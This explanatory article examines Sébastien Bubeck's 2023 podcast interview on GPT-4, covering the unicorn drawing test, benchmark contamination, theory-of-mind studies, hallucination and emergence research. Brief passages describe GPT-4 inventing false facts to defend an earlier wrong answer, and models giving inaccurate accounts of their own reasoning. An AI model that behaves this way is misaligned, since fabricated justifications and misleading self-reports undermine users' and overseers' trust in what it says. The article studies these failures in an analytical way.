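# Sébastien Bubeck's 2023 Microsoft Research Podcast interview on the physics of AI

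## The interview, the speaker and the model he had tested

"The Physics of AI" is a podcast interview from March 2023 in which the mathematician Sébastien Bubeck describes his experiments with GPT-4, a language model from the American company OpenAI. A language model is a computer program that writes text after being trained on a very large amount of it. Bubeck's team at Microsoft tested GPT-4 before the public could use it.

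The interview appeared on March 23, 2023 and runs for about 51 minutes. It was the first episode of Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a series in which the AI scientist and engineer Ashley Llorens talked with his colleagues about the newest models. OpenAI had announced GPT-4 nine days earlier. In the same month, Bubeck and his collaborators published their experiments with the model in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (the Sparks paper). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly a system with broad competence instead of skill at one task, so the title made a large claim for a very new product. The experiments used an early version of GPT-4, so outsiders who tried the released model were not testing quite the same thing.

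The transcript that Microsoft Research published with the audio contains errors. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, appears as "Alexa.NET", "failing" as "feigning", and "next-word prediction" once as "next. One prediction". Most are easy to correct from context. Bubeck was also speaking off the cuff and giving figures from memory, and some of what he said is less precise than what he would have put in a paper.

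Both speakers worked for Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor. The company had just released a new version of its Bing search engine that ran on the model, and Bubeck praised it during the interview. Llorens did not act as a sceptic, and told Bubeck that he had had "a very similar reaction" to GPT-4.

Microsoft had a commercial reason to want GPT-4 to look powerful, but it also had one not to want anyone to declare it AGI. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) has traced the history of a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. The clause stood for many years and appeared to end only in April 2026. Nothing in the interview suggests that Bubeck had the clause in mind, and he spoke freely about the model's failures, but it is relevant context for his explanation of why GPT-4 falls short of AGI in the full sense.

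### A theorist of bandits and bowls

Before he tested GPT-4, Bubeck worked in theoretical computer science, where researchers prove theorems. According to his résumé (Bubeck, 2017), he did his doctorate in Lille from 2007 to 2010, spent a year in Barcelona, was an assistant professor at Princeton for three years, and joined Microsoft Research in 2014.

His thesis dealt partly with bandit problems, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown average payouts and has to divide a limited number of pulls between learning about unfamiliar machines and playing the best one found so far. Theorists judge a strategy by its regret, the average amount the best machine would have paid minus the average amount the strategy earned. If the best machine pays an average of 60 cents a pull and a strategy earns an average of $52 over 100 pulls, the regret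 is $8. In 2009 Bubeck shared a best student paper award for work on minimax strategies, which keep worst-case regret as small as possible.

His other specialty was convex optimization, the search for the lowest point of a function shaped like a bowl. The shape makes proofs possible, because moving downhill in sensible steps leads to the bottom from any starting point. Microsoft Research lists two monographs by him, one on each subject. By the time of the interview he headed its Machine Learning Foundations group in Redmond, near Seattle.

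In 2024 Bubeck left Microsoft, where he had become vice president of generative AI research, for OpenAI. Microsoft said he wanted to continue his work on AGI, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft Phi developer Sebastian Bubeck joins OpenAI*. The speakers' list for *AI and the Future of Mathematics*, a panel discussion OpenAI filmed in August 2026, gives his position as "Technical Staff". In *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, an OpenAI podcast episode from April 2026, he described his job as trying to understand how AI can help mathematics and to evaluate how well models solve difficult problems.

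He also speaks for OpenAI. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, quotes him from the September press briefing on the company's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In 2023 Bubeck was judging a model made by Microsoft's partner, but he now discusses its successors as an OpenAI employee.

### How a model like GPT-4 writes

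GPT-4 is a neural network, a large mathematical function made of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed rule to the sum and passes the outcome to units in the next layer. A large language model has billions of these weights, called parameters, and nobody sets them by hand.

A network can only process numbers, so programmers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token by a list of numbers. The network then produces a probability for every token that could come next. Bubeck described this next-word prediction to Llorens as taking a partial text and predicting the word that follows.

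Developers train a network by adjusting its parameters until its predictions are good. To do that, they need a measure of how bad a prediction is, called the loss. In next-word prediction, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the word that came next. The loss is about 0.7 if the network gave that word a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred.

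The adjusting itself is the work of gradient descent. The gradient records how quickly the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed a little. The procedure moves every parameter a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss, then computes the gradient again and repeats:

new parameter = old parameter − step size × gradient

In a toy example of gradient descent with a single parameter w, the loss is (w − 3)², which is lowest at w = 3. At the starting point, w = 0, the loss is 9 and the gradient is −6. With a step size of 0.1, w moves to 0.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. With a step size of 1.1, w jumps past the target to 6.6 and the loss rises to about 13. Because this loss is bowl-shaped, theory guarantees that any positive step size below 1 eventually brings w to 3, and a step size of 0.5 does so in one step. A real network's loss has billions of dimensions and is not bowl-shaped,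 so that guarantee doesn't apply. People with Bubeck's training still puzzle over why gradient descent works so well there anyway. Bubeck described the practice more casually, saying that you "fiddle with the parameters".

Developers train the network on a huge, general collection of text before they train it for any particular job. Researchers call this stage pretraining. Bubeck never uses the word in the interview, although much of what he says is about it. Pretraining on text is very convenient because nobody has to label the text. The computer hides the next word, the network assigns probabilities to the possible words, and the hidden word shows how good those probabilities were.

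A network that can predict the next word can write text by doing so repeatedly. Suppose the text so far is "At breakfast she poured milk into her". The network might give "tea" a probability of 40 percent, "coffee" 35 percent and "cereal" 10 percent, and spread the rest over thousands of other words. (These figures are invented.) The program picks a word, say "tea", adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer text. The next four rounds might add "and", "opened", "the" and "newspaper", so that the sentence reads "At breakfast she poured milk into her tea and opened the newspaper". The procedure doesn't require a plan for the whole sentence.

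Bubeck told Llorens that GPT-4 had made him wonder whether people talk like this too. He said it does not feel that way, but perhaps he was "just coming up every time with the next word" when he spoke. He was fairly sure he did not do mathematics like that.

The text that goes into the network at each round is the model's context. It includes what the user has typed and what the model has written so far. After the program has picked "tea", that word affects every later prediction just as the user's words do. The basic procedure has no step that removes it, which matters a good deal when the word is a mistake. The model's parameters stay fixed while people use it, so the context is its only source of information about earlier parts of a conversation. In the GPT-4 that Bubeck tested, every new session started with an empty context, and nothing carried over from previous sessions.

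### Early access and a forecast overtaken

Some researchers at Microsoft could use GPT-4 in the months before its announcement. Bubeck and his colleagues gave it mathematical questions, puzzles and poems to analyze, and one colleague, Peter Lee, tested it on the rapper Black Thought. The answers were good, but each time Bubeck wondered whether the answer was somewhere on the internet and the model was only matching patterns. He also wondered how such simple components could add up to real intelligence. He changed his mind one night when GPT-4 drew him a unicorn by writing computer code.

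In Microsoft Research's transcript, Bubeck says he initially felt lucky to be among the first people to try the system, and very excited, partly for what he admitted was a selfish reason. He had never expected to live to see what he would call a real artificial intelligence. Now that he had, he could start to ask what intelligence is, a question that had seemed out of reach. Over the next few days, he began to worry about pace.

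As a doctoral student from 2007 to 2010, Bubeck had a rough timetable for AI. He expected a program to beat people at the board game Go by the end of the 2010s and language to follow about 20 years later, with multiplayer video games such as StarCraft II and Dota 2 somewhere in between.

Progress was faster than he had predicted. The program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and by 2019 programs were playing StarCraft II and Dota 2 at the level of top professionals. Bubeck said that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had "basically solved" language by the end of the decade, though OpenAI published it in 2020. His estimate for Go was a few years too cautious, and his estimate for language was nearly 20 years too cautious if one accepts that GPT-3 solved it. That is a generous reading, since by his own account GPT-4 still made up facts. His timetable had not included a general system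 like the one he believed he was now using.

This is one specialist's memory of a private forecast made more than ten years earlier, and it does not show what researchers in general expected. But he was well placed to judge, and another of his recollections fits with it. On the OpenAI podcast in 2026, he recalled his amazement that Minerva, a mathematics model Google released in 2022, could find the line through points in the plane when given their coordinates. "I fell from my chair," he said. Less than a year after Minerva's release, he gave the interview in which he credited GPT-4 with solving problems at the level of the mathematical Olympiad, the international contest for school students.

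Bubeck said in 2023 that it was unclear whether the acceleration would continue, and that if it did, it would "challenge a lot of things for us as human beings".

Bubeck made three main claims in the rest of the conversation. The first was that GPT-4 understands what it writes about and does not merely recall text about it. The second was that researchers should study how such abilities arise as physicists do, with small controlled experiments and simple mathematical models. The third was that GPT-4 already has general intelligence in a modest sense, but not in the full sense, because it keeps no memory between sessions and cannot easily learn anything new. He said society should discuss where the technology should go from there.

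## Understanding or memorization: the unicorn, the benchmarks and the failures

Bubeck's case that GPT-4 understands things rests mostly on one drawing. His team first tried puzzles and poems, but these could not show whether the model understood them or had memorized the answers. The web is full of solved puzzles and essays about poems, so he needed a task that nobody had already done.

Bubeck's three-year-old daughter was a fan of unicorns, and he often worked with TikZ, a language for drawing figures in LaTeX, the typesetting system mathematicians use for their papers. A TikZ program consists of instructions such as "fill an ellipse of this size at this point", and a computer must run it to produce a picture. One night he asked GPT-4 for a unicorn in TikZ. In Microsoft Research's transcript, he says the result wasn't perfect but was "really the concept of a unicorn", with a horn, a tail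 and fur.

His reasoning from there has four steps:

1. Nobody had put a TikZ drawing of a unicorn online.
2. GPT-4 therefore did not copy one.
3. The drawing had the right parts in the right places.
4. A system that can produce such a drawing without copying must have a concept of a unicorn.

### Ducks with horns

Bubeck was "pretty sure" of the first step, and asked who would draw a unicorn in a mathematical language. LaTeX users were doing so by August 2017, when tikzducks, a package that draws rubber ducks in TikZ, joined TeX Live, a standard collection of LaTeX software. karl's log entry (2017) for the update contains the code, including an option named "unicorn" that puts a horn on the duck's head. The horn is two straight lines between three points, tilted by 25 degrees, and the manual's example shows it on a pink duck with long purple hair. The following April, CTAN (2018), an archive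 of LaTeX packages, announced a version with an option called "horsetail".

The duck with a horn shows that it is risky to infer what is online from what seems sensible to draw, although it isn't a unicorn and copying its code would not have produced the drawing Bubeck described. He told Llorens that his team had run further experiments to confirm that the drawing was original, but he didn't describe them.

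A more serious objection is that GPT-4 could have drawn a unicorn without a finished one to copy, by combining pieces of other drawings with descriptions in words. *The TikZlings package* (samcarter, 2022) documents 25 little TikZ figures, including a sheep, a rhino and a snowman but no unicorn. A wikiHow guide, *Draw a Unicorn*, tells readers to draw two small circles under the horn for eyes, two curves for the body, four small rectangles for legs and a little tail. Anyone who can write a rectangle in TikZ can turn much of that into code.

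It is less clear that this explanation rules out understanding. The TikZlings manual names its rhino after Albrecht Dürer, who made his famous picture of a rhinoceros in 1515 without having seen one. He worked from a description and a sketch and gave the animal an extra horn on its back, but nobody concludes that he had no concept of a rhinoceros. *Large language models and (non-)linguistic recursion* (2023) makes a related argument about GPT-4's TikZ drawings of fractals, shapes that contain smaller copies of themselves. The paper concedes that the training data almost certainly included textbooks on fractals, but argues that people need prior training too.

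Having the pieces is not enough, either. In *Drawing pictures of animals with ChatGPT* (2023), a blog post from two months before GPT-4's announcement, a user asked ChatGPT to draw a cat, a dog, an elephant and a walrus in SVG, another language for drawing with code. The model was "not so great at this", even though cats and dogs are surely better represented online than unicorns. The comparison is informal and involves two different drawing languages, but it suggests that GPT-4 was better at putting pieces together, whatever one calls that ability.

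### What a concept has to do

The third step is the easiest to accept. *Beyond Words* (2023) describes the same request to GPT-4, with the task divided into body, legs, head, tail and horn. The code again drew something that resembled a unicorn, though *Beyond Words* adds that people may judge resemblance by different standards.

For the fourth step, Bubeck relied on a contrast with image classifiers, networks that take a picture and output a label such as "cat" or "dog". Researchers had found that alterations too small for a person to notice could completely change a classifier's answer. One way is to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels instead of the weights, then move every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. If each change shifts the network's score by 0.0001 and the effects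 add up, the total shift is 15, which may be enough to change the label from "dog" to "cat". Bubeck took such failures to mean that classifiers never "got the concept" of a cat or dog.

The contrast isn't quite fair. Researchers had looked for pictures that would fool the classifiers, whereas Bubeck gave GPT-4 a request that wasn't designed to make it fail, and he liked the result. A better test would change the task and check whether the model can still do it. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) did this by asking language models to write code that drew objects rotated or upside down, without ready-made rotation commands. The models also had to draw a line at the top of the canvas, to check that they understood the instruction. Across the paper's tasks, they could often handle the unfamiliar version but did consistently worse than on the familiar one. A person who has a concept of a house would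 also find it harder to draw one upside down, so this is evidence against a perfectly general ability more than against any concept at all.

Later researchers could look inside a model, which Bubeck could not do with GPT-4. In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) searched Anthropic's models for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable ideas. One feature responded to eyes in prose in several languages, to eyes in faces made of keyboard characters, and to the circles that serve as eyes in SVG code, even after the researchers had removed every comment that might identify those circles. The feature responded to a circle only if the code had already established a face, and the response disappeared when the researchers moved the eyes ahead of the face in the code.

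They could also change drawings by adjusting features as the model wrote. Turning down a "smile" feature produced a frown, with a straight mouth at intermediate settings, and other adjustments turned faces into cats or unicorns. There were also mistakes, such as a "mouth" feature that responded most strongly to a dog's red collar after some rearranging. Tarng and colleagues call the work preliminary and leave open whether the model pictures an image before drawing it. Still, this is better evidence for the fourth step than the unicorn was, because it links the parts of a drawing to the same ideas in ordinary language. But the evidence is about Claude, and GPT-4 may have worked differently.

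Current models have at least some concepts if having a concept means connecting words, parts and positions in a way that carries over to new cases. But if it requires experience of the things themselves, no drawing could show whether a model has one. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) says this debate is repetitive partly because neither side has a compelling definition of intelligence.

### Two complaints about benchmarks

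Researchers usually compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Bubeck thought benchmarks were nearly irrelevant to GPT-4. One problem was contamination, which occurs when the training data includes test questions or answers. His example was BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from Google and many outside contributors. Its files contain a long random string so that developers can find them and keep them out of training. GPT-4 knew the string, which it could not have guessed by luck.

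Bubeck concluded that GPT-4 had "seen all of Big Bench", but it could have learned the benchmark's canary string from a handful of files. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 technical report that portions of the benchmark had accidentally got into the training data, and it left BIG-bench out of its results.

His other complaint was that the benchmarks were too easy, and he put the American bar and medical licensing exams in the same category. But if GPT-4 may have seen the answers, as his first complaint implies, a top score can't show that the questions were easy for it. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor raised contamination as a problem for GPT-4's exam results at the time. They discussed a small test in which the programmer Horace He gave GPT-4 easy problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones.

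That is a reason to be cautious about the mock job interviews Bubeck described. GPT-4 passed practice interviews for software engineers at Amazon, Google and Meta, and on the Amazon one it beat every human user of the practice website. Bubeck himself warned against reading too much into these results. An interviewer who sees a person solve a hard problem can safely assume much that the test doesn't measure, such as that the person will remember tomorrow what the team decided today. GPT-4 started each session with no memory of earlier ones, so the interview could measure its coding accurately and still be a poor guide to how it would do the job.

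Bubeck instead wanted to test creativity and interaction, which are hard to score. If a benchmark asks for a positive movie review and uses one written by a person as the reference answer, a review that differs from it may be worse or better. He thought GPT-4 often did better than the people who had written the training examples.

His remarks on contamination also weaken his argument. He told Llorens, "We don't know exactly what data it is being trained on," but the unicorn argument begins with a claim about what that data lacked. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Pride goes before destruction, a haughty spirit before a fall* that OpenAI and Microsoft had published long papers about a model without revealing its architecture or training set. According to 2024 lecture slides from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college, Marcus concluded that scientists could not seriously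 test the claim of general intelligence without access to the data.

Marcus is right that we can't be certain, but the argument doesn't require certainty. TikZ unicorns were certainly rare, and a model is less likely to copy a rare drawing than to repeat the answer to a popular exam question. But the test is no longer original. The Prompting Guide's *Drawing TiKZ Diagram* now includes Bubeck's request, so a good unicorn from a newer model is much weaker evidence of understanding.

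### Search engines and other minds

Bubeck accepted that answering hard questions is not enough for intelligence, since search engines do it and nobody calls them intelligent. He said GPT-4 was different because it could inspect its answers, explain itself and hold a discussion.

It has proved hard to tell from outside whether a model is searching or thinking. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Olson (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had taken the answers from the internet. Marcus, in *Erdosgate*, wrote that Bubeck was among those who had posted the news, and noted that people had understood "found a solution" to mean an original discovery. Finding forgotten solutions is useful, but the claim of originality had the same weakness as the unicorn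 argument, because it depended on nobody having done the thing before.

A model's reports about itself are doubtful evidence too. The AI Weirdness blog post *ASCII art by chatbot* describes asking ChatGPT to draw a unicorn in keyboard characters and rate the result. ChatGPT produced something like a melting person in a dress and gave it 8 out of 10. A model can also be wrong about how it reached an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the approximate sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

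Bubeck's boldest claim about interaction was that he could not distinguish GPT-4 from an adult in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. He said a recent paper had put ChatGPT at roughly the level of a seven-year-old. He gave the example of an argument with his wife in which he didn't understand what she wanted from him. He described it to GPT-4 and learned something from its advice.

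Psychologists usually test theory of mind with stories about false beliefs. In one, a woman finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the test is to say what she thinks is inside. These stories are common in the psychological literature, so contamination is a worry here too. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Tomer Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still answered that she expected chocolate. This is rather like fooling an image classifier by altering a few pixels. However, GPT-3.5 was an older model than the one Bubeck was praising.

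The best support for Bubeck came later. *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared GPT-4 with nearly two thousand people. GPT-4 matched or beat them at recognizing false beliefs, hints and irony. It did badly at spotting a faux pas, apparently because it tended not to give a definite answer about what the speaker had known.

Michal Kosinski's *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024) reported much weaker performance by GPT-4, which solved 75 percent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds did in earlier studies. To pass a task, a model had to answer all 16 questions correctly, including questions about versions of the story in which nobody was mistaken. A model with an independent 95 percent chance of getting each question right would pass only 44 percent of such tasks (0.95^16 ≈ 0.44). GPT-4 could therefore seem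 like an adult in conversation and still score like a child on these tasks. Bubeck's impression was reasonable, but it came from a less strict kind of test.

### A sum that needs a plan

Bubeck didn't hide GPT-4's weaknesses, and his favorite demonstration was a piece of arithmetic:

3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588

The task is to change one digit on the left side of 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588 so that the total changes by a given amount. Suppose the target is 595, which is 7 more than 588. Raising the 3 by one adds 7, and raising the first 7 by one adds 3. Raising a digit of 21 by one adds 270 or 27, and raising a digit of 27 by one adds 210 or 21. Only changing the 3 can add exactly 7, so it has to become a 4, which gives 4 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 595.

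A person finds this by trying digits and discarding the ones that fail. According to Bubeck, GPT-4 instead named a digit more or less at random. Because it predicted one word at a time, it committed to the digit before checking whether it worked. The wrong digit was then part of its context, and it would "do anything to justify it".

Muru Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the same weakness in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked questions that models tended to answer with an immediate yes or no, such as whether a large number is prime. After a wrong answer, the models often invented facts to support it, such as a false factorization. When shown those false statements separately, GPT-4 recognized 87 percent of them as wrong. So it often had the knowledge to avoid the mistake, but went wrong because of what it had already written.

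Bubeck noticed that GPT-4 did better at arithmetic if he asked it to print every step. Developers have since built on that effect by training models to reason at length before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1*, a January 2025 paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how the company did this. The model writes out its working, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely. On problems from an American mathematics competition, one version's success rate rose from about 16 percent to over 70 percent during training. That version also began to stop partway, reconsider and try another approach, which the digit puzzle requires.

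Bubeck had suspected that next-word prediction might be a fine way to create intelligence but too limiting as a way to generate text. He was right that something had to change, but reasoning models still produce one token after another. They have learned to identify failed attempts as failures in their output, so they no longer have to continue as if an earlier error were correct.

Even models without this training can plan a little. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for a possible final word, such as "rabbit", were active before it began the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations took far more planning, so the claim that models cannot plan is no longer true of the best ones.

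Reasoning at length improves a model's results, but the written reasoning may not accurately show how the model reached its answer. A Persuasion podcast interview raises the possibility that the model uses English-looking words with private meanings, or that some other process produces the answer.

### Two kinds of hallucination

Bubeck used "hallucination" for anything a model makes up. He included arithmetic slips, since a model that skips a step has in effect made up the idea that the step was unnecessary. He thought hallucination was related to creativity, which also produces things that are not in the source material. He cared about whether the model had something to check against.

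If GPT-4 summarizes a document and adds a detail that isn't there, a second copy of GPT-4 can compare the summary with the document and find the error. Bubeck believed that this kind of hallucination could be "fully solved soon". Open questions about the world were harder. When his team asked where the McDonald's was at Seattle's airport, GPT-4 answered gate C2 instead of B3, and the conversation contained nothing to check the answer against.

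He was too optimistic about summaries. In early 2025 Vectara, which measures how often models add unsupported claims to summaries of short documents, reported a rate of about 14 percent for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and 4 percent for the same company's ordinary model. Training a model to reason had not eliminated the problem. OpenAI found something similar in its test of open questions about people. In April 2025, its reasoning model o3 hallucinated on 33 percent of the questions, compared with 16 percent for the earlier o1.

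Search engines help with questions like the one about the airport, as long as the pages they find are accurate. In *April fools bring May hallucinations*, Marcus describes how Google's AI treated a joke about a made-up physics problem as real, although all its search results were a few days old and came from one social network. The model relied on false text in its context, much as GPT-4 relied on its own wrong digit.

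Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, offered an explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least a fifth of them wrong. The model could still answer that it doesn't know, but most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, compared with zero for admitting ignorance.

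The paper proposes taking points away for errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and no answer scores 0, a model with probability p of being right can expect p − 3(1 − p) points from answering, which is positive only if p is above 75 percent. The same model would then do best by not answering the question about the McDonald's unless it was more than 75 percent sure of the gate. On this account, hallucination persists partly because of the benchmarks that Bubeck wanted to leave behind, though he didn't mention this problem with them.

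Bubeck left open whether hallucination was a "fatal error" that nobody would ever fix. Marcus, in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, written three years after ChatGPT's release, holds that the chatbot's recurring failures are inherent to the technology. Kalai and colleagues disagree, since a language model can always avoid stating falsehoods by declining to answer. But a model that declines too often would be of little use, so the practical difficulty is getting it to judge how likely it is to be right.

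## Studying language models as physicists study matter

GPT-4 was trained only to predict the next word, and nobody taught it what a unicorn is. Bubeck called it "kind of a miracle" that intelligence came out of this training, and he thought perhaps only OpenAI had expected it.

Bubeck started his explanation with AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network. Its developers trained it to label pictures of cats, dogs and cars, and its first layers learned to detect edges. It was not explicitly trained to find edges, but the shapes in pictures have them. Bubeck took this as typical of deep learning, which extracts the latent structure of a dataset, meaning regularities that nobody has labeled. He suggested that GPT-4's data was so large and varied that "the only latent structure that unifies all of this data is intelligence".

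He called this a crazy sentence and said it might take decades to find out whether it was correct. It is hard to test partly because nobody knows what intelligence would look like in a table of weights, whereas a researcher can display the weights of an early layer as a picture and see the edge detectors. "Only" may also be too strong, since a large collection of separate skills might predict varied text almost as well.

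Bubeck also thought that "machine learning" had become the wrong name. When critics complained that language models need far more text than any person sees, he answered that training is closer to evolution than to a person's learning, because it draws on the experience of "millions, billions of entities". That is a fair answer to the complaint about quantity, since babies start with brains that evolution has already shaped, but it describes how training works only loosely. Evolution needs a population that varies and reproduces, while gradient descent calculates how to improve a single network. GPT-4 was also trained on text written by people who were already intelligent, and evolution had no equivalent.

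### Sudden abilities and the choice of score

Bubeck wanted to study emergence, the appearance of new abilities as developers enlarge a network and its data. He described a Google experiment with models of 8, 60 and 500 billion parameters. The smallest could understand language, the middle one could suddenly translate, and the largest could suddenly explain jokes.

He was evidently thinking of PaLM, whose three versions had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Google's announcement, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022), shows the largest version explaining a new joke about a whale. But it also reports that PaLM's average score on 58 BIG-bench tasks rose steadily, by about the same number of points each time the model's size was multiplied by a given factor. Performance can jump on a single task even while the average across tasks rises smoothly.

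In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One of their examples is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its design was the cause. PaLM used the same general design and scored much better than chance at 540 billion parameters.

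Later in 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the models. Suppose four models, from small to large, have a 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent chance (p) of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right. The average number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 3.5 to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. But if the whole answer has to be right and the digits are independent, the models score 0.2, 3, 17 and 59 percent (p⁵), which looks like a sudden improvement in arithmetic.

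Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3 models of different sizes. The jump in arithmetic disappeared when they measured how far each answer was from the right one. When they used a larger set of questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-bench appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores.

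This is a good objection to the claim that something inside the models must have changed suddenly. It is less useful for predicting what the next model will do, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the loss improved steadily on some tasks while accuracy stayed near chance, but they could not use this to predict when accuracy would rise sharply.

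Some jumps also remain when the score is changed. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small networks at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. At many sizes, some networks could add the longer numbers and others could not, and the two groups remained distinct under a continuous score. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains one network per size, as developers of large models usually do, will therefore see a jump wherever one network fails and the next larger one succeeds. Networks with a single layer never managed the longer sums, so there was also a minimum size for success.

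*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, likewise concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. Nobody has trained PaLM hundreds of times, so we can't tell whether it needs 540 billion parameters to explain jokes or whether some 62-billion-parameter versions would also have learned to do so.

### Pure water

Physicists have thought about emergence for much longer. Wei and colleagues trace their definition to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Bubeck pointed out that physics studies how large numbers of interacting particles produce behavior that no single particle has, and proposed borrowing its methods.

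Bubeck compared GPT-4 to a waterfall. Someone who sees a waterfall in summer and again in winter will notice that it has frozen, but stones and algae make it hard to work out the phases of water from that. A physicist would study pure water in a laboratory. In his talk *Physics of AI*, Bubeck named two methods: controlled experiments, and toy mathematical models whose reasoning need not be fully rigorous. Researchers then have to test a toy model's predictions in a real experiment. His example of a controlled experiment was LEGO, and his example of a toy model was a study of threshold neurons.

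### LEGO

LEGO is short for Learning Equality and Group Operations. Bubeck and five colleagues at Microsoft introduced it in a paper about transformers, the type of network behind GPT-4 and most other language models (Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*). Every variable in a LEGO problem is either 1 or −1, and each clause sets one variable equal to another or to its negative:

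a = +1; b = −a; e = +b; f = +e; d = −f; c = +d

Since a is 1, b is −1. Both e and f are copies of b, so they are −1 too. Since d is −f, it is 1, and c is a copy of d, so it is also 1. The network receives the clauses in random order and has to find the chain itself.

In the main experiment each chain had 12 variables, but during training the researchers gave the networks the answers for only the first six, to see whether a network that had learned to take six steps could take more. They compared BERT, a Google language model with 12 layers, and ALBERT, a variant that uses the same weights in every layer. Starting from random weights, BERT learned the first six variables but did only a little better than chance on the seventh. ALBERT was nearly perfect on the seventh and eighth and had some success with the ninth, which makes sense, since a repeated layer suits a task that repeats one step.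 A BERT pretrained on ordinary text got much further than the one with random weights and needed far less training on LEGO.

Surprisingly, pretraining on ordinary text helped BERT just as much when "=" and "−" were replaced with arbitrary symbols, which suggests that the benefit did not come from having already learned what those symbols meant. Zhang and colleagues then examined the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns a weight to every other token. Some heads in the pretrained BERT linked each token to its other appearances in the text, which the researchers called association. Others linked neighboring tokens, which they called manipulation. LEGO requires both, because association carries the value of a from "a = +1" to "b = −a", and manipulation applies the minus sign and passes the result to b.

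To test whether these patterns were responsible, the researchers trained two heads in every layer of a BERT with random weights to produce the patterns on random strings of tokens, a method they called mimicking. The resulting network had not been trained on any sentences, but it gained much of the advantage that pretraining had given. In a harder version of LEGO, based on the rotations and reflections of a triangle, mimicking worked at least as well as pretraining.

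When the researchers supplied the answers for all 12 variables, networks that started with random weights learned the last variable before almost all the others, probably by counting minus signs. In the example above, c is the only variable that appears once, so it must come last, and the two minus signs cancel to give 1. This shortcut gives the right answer without following the chain, but it fails when a clause appears twice. It also hindered learning. Networks given the answers for the first five variables and the last one did worse on those in between than networks given only the first five. The pretrained and mimicking networks seemed to avoid the shortcut.

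Even the successful networks may not have reasoned step by step. The pretrained BERT did very well on chains of 20 variables, although it had only 12 layers and so could not have resolved them one per layer. Accuracy varied a good deal between runs, but pretraining helped in all of them.

Bubeck simplified this considerably for the podcast. He described network A, trained on systems of linear equations, and network B, trained on the equations plus all of Wikipedia. Network A could solve systems with three variables but not four or five, while network B could solve them all. The paper uses chains of signs instead of systems of equations. BERT saw ordinary text before LEGO, not alongside it, and was pretrained mainly to fill in hidden words rather than predict the next one. In both versions, general text helped a network with longer problems than it had trained on.

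The interview and the paper differ more over why pretraining helped. Bubeck told Llorens that varied data had forced network B to find "unifying principles" and components of intelligence, which it could then combine. In the paper, he and his colleagues suggested that the benefit might come from a simple "better initialization", meaning a better starting point, rather than from complex knowledge. These accounts are compatible if a component of intelligence can be as modest as finding the other places where a symbol occurs. That ability is useful for almost any text, and the networks did combine it with another. But the mimicking experiment shows that a network can learn both abilities from random tokens, without varied data. LEGO supports the idea that pretraining produces reusable parts, but offers little support for the much bigger claim that intelligence is what unifies the data.

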